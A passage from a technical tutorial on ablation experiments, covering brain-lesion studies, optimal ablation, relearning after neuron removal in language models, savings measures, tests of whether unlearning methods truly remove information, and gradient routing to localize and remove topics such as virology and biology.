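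Leaks through the mask are mostly a problem for pixels, because a pixel mask changes from image to image and can reveal the label. An ablation usually removes the same parameters for every input, so the pattern of removals can't reveal an image's label. It can still make the network easier or harder to train.

### Silencing and destroying brain regions

Neuroscientists can silence a brain region temporarily or destroy it permanently, and the two methods sometimes give opposite results. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), temporarily silencing a region disrupted skills that survived its destruction.

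The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They then injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, into the motor cortex on the side that controls the preferred paw. All five rats became much worse at the task. But in an earlier study, rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed well when first tested 5 to 10 days after the damage. One rat underwent both procedures. The lowest dose of the drug disrupted its movements, but ten days after the permanent damage it performed as well as before. The drug had probably reached much less tissue than the damage covered, so the difference can't be explained by the drug affecting a larger area.

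The other experiments were on the songs of zebra finches. A brain region called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif in five birds, their songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds didn't sing on the first day, but they started again on the second with songs that were close to normal.

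To find out what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC activity dropped immediately, and resting activity recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song had reliably returned to its old form by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had returned by the third.

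Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is "permissive" for singing rather than "instructive". HVC normally needs Nif's input to work, but the input doesn't contain the song. Silencing Nif showed that the intact bird depended on it, but it would have been wrong to infer that Nif stored the song. The constant unit in the earlier example, which keeps another signal above zero, plays a similar role in a neural network.

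The case depends on the animals having recovered without practice. The rats did not perform the task between the damage and the test, and the birds with damage on both sides did not sing, so they couldn't have relearned by trial and error. Each animal recovered its own earlier version of the skill, so the surviving circuits must already have held it. Recovery probably happens because neurons receiving less input become more excitable until they are about as active as before, though the experiments don't rule out other mechanisms. This adjustment needs no information about whether the song is right, and in a simulated chain of neurons it was enough to restore the sequence.

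The closest equivalent in an artificial network is recomputing the normalization statistics on unlabelled data, which also restores a normal range of activity without correcting any answers. Ordinary retraining is more like practice, because it compares the network's answers with the right ones. So the animal experiments support letting a network recalibrate before measuring the damage, but not letting it relearn the task.

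Recovery is harder to interpret when practice is possible. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the damaged region was never directly involved, or because another region compensated for its loss. A region that isn't needed to perform a skill may also have been needed to learn it. Otchy and colleagues cite evidence that Nif helps young birds learn to imitate a song and that rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task.

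### Reducing the mismatch without relearning

For a neural network, an experimenter can often reduce the mismatch by choosing a better replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 10 + s, where s is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The next layer subtracts 10 and outputs s, which is the right answer. Another component outputs t, which has variance 1 and correlation 0.95 with s, but the network does not use t.

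| What happens to the first component | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Left intact | 0 |
| Replaced with zero | 101 |
| Replaced with its output on a random other input | 2 |
| Replaced with its average, 10 | 1 |
| Replaced with zero, then the next layer retrained | 0.0975 |

Losing s raises the error by 1, because without it the network can do no better than output zero every time. Replacing the component's output with zero adds another 100, because the next layer still subtracts 10. Replacing it with the component's output on a random other input keeps the signal in its normal range, but half the time this supplies the wrong s, which the network then uses. Retraining removes the error from the subtraction, but it also makes the network use t, which brings the error below 1. Zeroing the component therefore overstates its contribution about a hundredfold, and retraining understates it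 about tenfold.

The average is the best constant in this case because the next layer is linear and the error is squared. In a real network, the average may be a value the component rarely or never outputs. For example, a component that outputs only 1 or −1, equally often, never outputs its average of zero. Li and Janson therefore search for the least damaging constant by gradient descent, starting from the average. They call this optimal ablation.

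For the median component of GPT-2-small in their test, replacing the output with the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with its average, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with the component's output on a random other input. As with zeroing, the extra damage came from the replacement values rather than from lost information. So about two thirds of that component's measured importance under mean ablation was an artefact, as was more than four fifths under random replacement.

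Replacing many connections at once with the best constants also did much less damage than replacing them with outputs from the same sentence with different names, even though those outputs keep much of the information about the sentence and a constant keeps none. A carefully matched replacement can therefore still do damage by giving later layers misleading information.

Optimal ablation is a very limited form of retraining because it fits only a constant. A constant can't vary with the input, so it can't restore the model's ability to tell one case from another, though it could shift the model towards the answer that is more common overall. Optimal ablation doesn't remove every artefact, since every available value may give the later layers false information. It also doesn't correct for duplicates or self-repair. For a single weight, the equivalent is to set the weight to zero and adjust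 the bias of the unit it fed, which replaces the weight's varying contribution with a constant.

Another remedy is to train the model in advance to cope with removals. Madsen and colleagues did this while fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa. They left half of each batch of examples intact and hid a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. The model had then learned to handle missing words, so they could test many explanations on it without retraining it each time. Across 16 datasets, importance scores that worked by hiding words became consistently more accurate. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes a model to reduce the mismatch when testing explanations.

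Dropout is a rough way to prepare a model for the removal of hidden units. This approach suits a model that someone is about to train anyway, because researchers can then study the same model that people will use. It is less useful for explaining an existing model, since the extra training produces a different one. Training with parts missing may also make the model rely less on any single part, which would change the importance that the experimenter set out to measure.

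## What relearning shows about where a function was held

Suppose a language model answers questions about capital cities. An experimenter zeroes a group of its units, and the model now gets every capital wrong. After some retraining on a list of countries and capitals, it gets nearly all of them right. At least three accounts of the removed units fit these results:

- They never held the capitals. Removing them upset the signals that other units needed, and retraining repaired the disruption.
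- They held the capitals, and the surviving units learned them again from the list.
- They held some of the capitals, or one step in looking them up, and the rest remained in the surviving units.

Accuracy before and after retraining could be the same in all three cases. An experimenter needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as how quickly the ability returned and whether it also returned for countries not on the list.

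### Removing and relearning place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, examined the insides of models as they regained a removed ability. They fine-tuned several small language models to find names in text and label each as a person, place, organisation or something else. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded, on average, to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained the models.

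They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the real names it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either one is low. After the removal, the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, which gives an F1 of 0.034. These are the averages over three runs, including a control on a second model, DistilGPT2:

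| Model and neurons removed | Intact | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Two epochs of retraining recovered about 98% of what DistilBERT had lost. These scores cover all four kinds of name, so the loss was not specific to places. On place names alone, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 in one run, no worse than the overall score. When Lo and colleagues instead removed the half of the neurons most tied to people's names, overall F1 fell to 0.037. Removing either half broke the whole task, so the collapse is poor evidence that the first half held place names in particular.

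To find out where the concept had gone, Lo and colleagues ranked the surviving neurons again after retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the upper half of the ranking fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%, after adjusting for how many neurons each layer had left. They conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. However, because half of the neurons always fall in the upper half, even in a model that can't recognise places at all, these shares show where the response to place names is strongest but not how strong it is.

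In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8% after targeted removal and retraining, but Lo and colleagues report that it rose from 7% to 28% in the random-removal control. Both experiments started from an intact DistilGPT2 fine-tuned in the same way, so the starting shares should be similar. The before and after figures for random removal may have been swapped. If so, random removal lowered the share from 28% to 7%, almost the same shift as targeted removal, and the move to earlier layers has little to do with which neurons they removed.

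They also examined what the neurons that took over had responded to before. For each neuron, they listed the five words that activated it most in the original model and the five that did so after retraining. They turned the words into vectors, which are similar for words with similar meanings, and compared the average vectors of the two lists. In DistilBERT, neurons that ended up responding strongly to place names had mostly responded to related words before. One neuron's original list included "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after two epochs its list was "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus".

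This looks like the surviving neurons re-using something they already had. But another neuron's list went from "106", "Homer" and "39" to "Aires", "Civic" and "Lumpur", which looks more like learning from scratch. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar lists whether or not they had picked up place names, so similarity doesn't explain which neurons picked them up. Lo and colleagues advise caution about the link.

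### When random removal does more damage

In DistilGPT2, removing the neurons most tied to place names lowered F1 by 0.049, while removing a random half lowered it by 0.224. The ranking was therefore worse than chance at identifying what this model relied on to label names. Lo and colleagues suggest that random neurons probably don't hold the concepts critical for the task, but if so, removing them should have done less damage than removing the place-name neurons.

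Much of the difference probably comes from which layers the neurons were in. Only 1% of the top half came from the model's earliest layer, which every later layer depends on, while a random half takes the same proportion of every layer. Randomly removing as many neurons from each layer as the top half contained would have shown whether the ranking picked out important neurons within each layer.

More basically, ranking neurons by response can fail because it doesn't measure whether later layers use a neuron's output. A neuron may respond strongly to place names without affecting any later layer, while one that responds identically to every word may be essential. Lo and colleagues don't report DistilGPT2's F1 on place names alone, so the ranking may still have found the right neurons for places. They also don't report the effect of random removal for DistilBERT, where targeted removal did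 far more damage.

The recovery doesn't rule out any of the three accounts of the removed neurons, because Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same labelled task, which taught them to recognise place names again. DistilGPT2 ended up better than it had been when intact, presumably because its original fine-tuning had stopped too early, after three epochs. DistilBERT recovered in two epochs, only one fewer than the intact model had needed to learn the task.

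### Savings

Psychologists have a measure for this kind of comparison. People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, even when they can't recall any of it, and the difference is called savings:

savings = 1 − (training needed to relearn) / (training needed to learn it the first time).

If the model in the opening example first learned its capitals in 1,000 steps and relearns them in 200, the savings are 80%. This suggests the ablation left something useful behind, but not necessarily the capitals. The model may relearn quickly because it can still distinguish countries from cities. A better comparison is a model with the same units missing that had learned everything except the capitals. If that model needs 250 steps, whatever the first model retained about capitals in particular saves only 50 of them, or 20%.

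Hinton and Sejnowski reported in 1986 that a neural network relearned quickly after they corrupted its weights with noise, and that retraining it on some items also improved its performance on others. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, looked for the same effects after removing connections, and extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title (1996).

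Plaut was interested in people who lose the ability to read after brain damage. One patient practised 12 of 24 words containing "-ough", such as "bough", with pictures of their meanings. Afterwards the patient read all 12 practised words correctly, up from four, and seven of the other 12, up from one, although learning what "bough" means shouldn't help someone read "cough". Other patients improved only on the words they practised.

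Plaut trained a network to learn the meanings of 40 short words. One set of connections led from the letters to an intermediate layer, which produced a rough version of the meaning. A loop through "clean-up" units then corrected it. Plaut removed either 30% of the connections from the letters or 50% of those from the clean-up units, choosing the amounts so that either removal left about 20% of words correct. The network then practised 20 of the words and was tested on all 40.

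| Connections removed | Practice needed to reach 90% on practised words | Change on unpractised words |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up units to meaning | Under 20 passes | From 20% to 68% correct |
| Letters to intermediate layer | Over 40 passes | None, or slightly worse |

The immediate damage was the same, but recovery after retraining differed greatly. Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so practising the clean-up on some words helps with others. Spelling has no such relation to meaning, so once the connections from the letters are gone, the network has to relearn each word's link to its meaning separately.

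### Recovery and generalization

*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery from generalization as sources of improvement on unpractised items. Recovery depends on what the network originally learned, whereas generalization would produce the same improvement in a network that had never learned the items. Both may have contributed in Plaut's clean-up case. The intact connections from the letters still carried information about each unpractised word, and the network may also have learned general corrections from practice.

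A two-weight example shows how recovery can happen without generalization. A network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned two facts. The input is (1, 1) for fact A and (1, 0) for fact B. The correct answers, t_A and t_B, are each independently 1 or −1, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Now add random errors d₁ and d₂ to the weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output for B is wrong by d₁, a mean squared error of 1. Retraining on A alone changes both weights by the same amount, since both of A's inputs are 1, and stops when A is right. This subtracts (d₁ + d₂)/2 from each weight. The error on B is then

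d₁ − (d₁ + d₂)/2 = (d₁ − d₂)/2,

which has a mean square of 0.5. Half of the error on B has gone, although B played no part in the retraining.

A network that never learned either fact and starts with both weights at zero also has a mean squared error of 1 on B. Training on A sets both weights to t_A/2, so its output for B is t_A/2 and its mean squared error on B rises to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Both networks started with the same error on B, but only the one that had already learned B improved.

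Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove for neural network models that this kind of recovery necessarily follows when a network distributes each association across shared weights. The example uses noise because deleting a weight would leave too few to hold both facts, whereas a larger network would still have enough.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this logic to test "unlearning" methods, which further train a language model so that it stops giving certain answers. They test whether these methods remove information or only make it harder to reach. They count a fact as completely removed if the mutual information between the final weights and the correct answer is zero, meaning that the weights would not have been predictably different if the answer had been different.

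Nobody can calculate whether a real model's weights still contain a fact after unlearning, so researchers test this indirectly. They collect facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of various events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on most of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't include the tested facts, so if the model recovers them, they must still have been in the weights.

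They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining, to account for any benefit from the extra training. With every method they tested, accuracy on held-out facts from the models' original training returned to at least 88% of this baseline, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

Two checks support the design. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on held-out birthdays after training on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. In the other check, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to stop giving the answers. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%, so the test detected facts that were still in the model.

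An experimenter could use the same design after an ablation. In the opening example, the experimenter would retrain the model on half of the countries and then test it on the others. If the model could again name the capitals of those other countries, the surviving units must have held them, because the retraining did not teach them. The removed units might still have held a second copy or helped to look the capitals up, so the test is better evidence about the surviving units than about the removed ones.

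If the held-out capitals did not return, the result would be less conclusive. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so recovering some would not expose the rest. The design also works badly for skills such as recognising place names, because practice on some names helps with new ones. Lo and colleagues therefore could not have distinguished recovery of the old skill from new learning by leaving a few places out of their retraining data.

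### Networks with a known location

These experiments try to infer where a trained network holds a function. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead choose the place before training starts. Ordinarily, every training example can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example, so that the network learns chosen material mainly in a chosen region. Cloud and colleagues suggest that Lo and colleagues' models relearned so quickly because it is very hard to find the exact parameters behind an ability after training.

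In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general educational web text and for 20 steps on just two virology texts. The table gives the rise in loss over the intact model:

| Test text | Immediately after removal | After retraining | Recoverability |
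|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 | 89% |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 | 98% |

Judged by immediate damage alone, the region seems to matter more for general text than for virology, the opposite of what the training was designed to produce. After retraining, the remaining damage to virology is almost six times the remaining damage to general text. The virology damage extends beyond the 20 routed words, since it is still 0.171 when those words are left out.

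This result seems to favor retraining before measuring, since the intended location is known, but part of the contrast could arise simply because the retraining used much more of the general text than of the virology text. A fairer test would use the same amount of each. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues checked that the routing mattered. When they added and deleted the same number of units without routing, the deletion had a negligible effect.

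Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, make the separation stricter. Their update for parameter k on example x amounts to

θₖ ← θₖ − η mₖ(x) ∂L/∂θₖ,

where mₖ(x) is 0 if x is labelled as material to isolate and k lies outside the designated region, and 1 otherwise. On some of the other examples, they also set the designated parameters to zero while the network computes its output. The rest of the network therefore practises working without them, which should reduce the mismatch when they are finally removed.

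In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled so that it could change any parameter. After they removed the reserved heads and units, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of what the unlabelled text taught had leaked into the rest of the network. Among models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less.

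To measure how much fine-tuning it takes to relearn a removed topic, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a similar region for biology. After removing that region, they fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. They repeated the fine-tuning with models that had never trained on the biology articles, and with an ordinary model after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal signals on the chosen topic.

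| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used | Savings compared with strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million | 86% |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 7% |
| Trained without biology or related subjects (strict filtering) | 350 | 92 million | 0% |
| Biology localized, then removed | 350 | 92 million | 0% |

The filtered models are the control for measuring relearning savings, because they learned nearly everything except biology. After RMU, relearning took only a seventh as long as it did for the filtered models, so RMU had left most of the information in place. After the designated region was removed, relearning took as long as it did for a filtered model, which had never seen the articles. The surviving parameters therefore held little of the biology, so most of it must have been in the removed ones.

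The localized model was slightly worse on general text, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also ran the relearning test on filtered models that they had trained for less time, so that these models matched the localized one on general text. In the later stages, the localized model relearned at about the same rate as the one trained without biology articles. The match is slightly less certain in the early stages, but any difference there is much smaller than the gap between 50 steps and 350.

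### Testing importance scores against a known answer

Importance scores can be checked against such a network because its designated units are known. An experimenter could compute a score for every feed-forward unit in the Wikipedia model, once on biology articles and once on other articles, and rank the units by the difference. Subtracting matters because biology articles also require grammar and common words, which the shared units handle. A good score should rank the designated units near the top.

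One way to grade an importance score is to pair each designated unit with each undesignated unit and count how often the designated one scores higher. This would happen in about half of the pairs if the score were worthless and in all of them if it were perfect. Only 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer are designated, so a random choice of 64 would contain one of them on average. The experimenter can do this before retraining, then compare the ranking with the immediate damage and with how much retraining it takes to restore the function.

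In a similar test on the bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters, separately for the designated region and for the other parameters. As expected, the designated region had much larger relative gradients on Spanish than on English. The other parameters had similar relative gradients on both languages, even though removing the designated region removed most of the model's Spanish. Gradients can therefore help find the region, but a large gradient elsewhere doesn't show that those parameters hold the language. The test also compared only two large groups of parameters, which is much easier than ranking single units.

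A score that does well on such a network might not work elsewhere, because training has already made the rest of this network work without the designated units, while ordinary networks contain duplicates and backups that distort scores. Failure would be more informative, since a score that can't find a region built to be separate is unlikely to find a function that training has spread across the network. Only the region's boundary is known, so the test also can't show whether a score correctly identifies which of the 64 units matter most.

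Newer versions would allow harder tests. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a language model with a shared core and a separate module for each of several kinds of data, so a test could check whether a score identifies the right module for each. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, up from at most 5 billion. The method routes new learning into small added modules while the original parameters stay frozen, so the location is known only for what the model learned in that last stage. Its earlier abilities may be anywhere in the frozen parameters.
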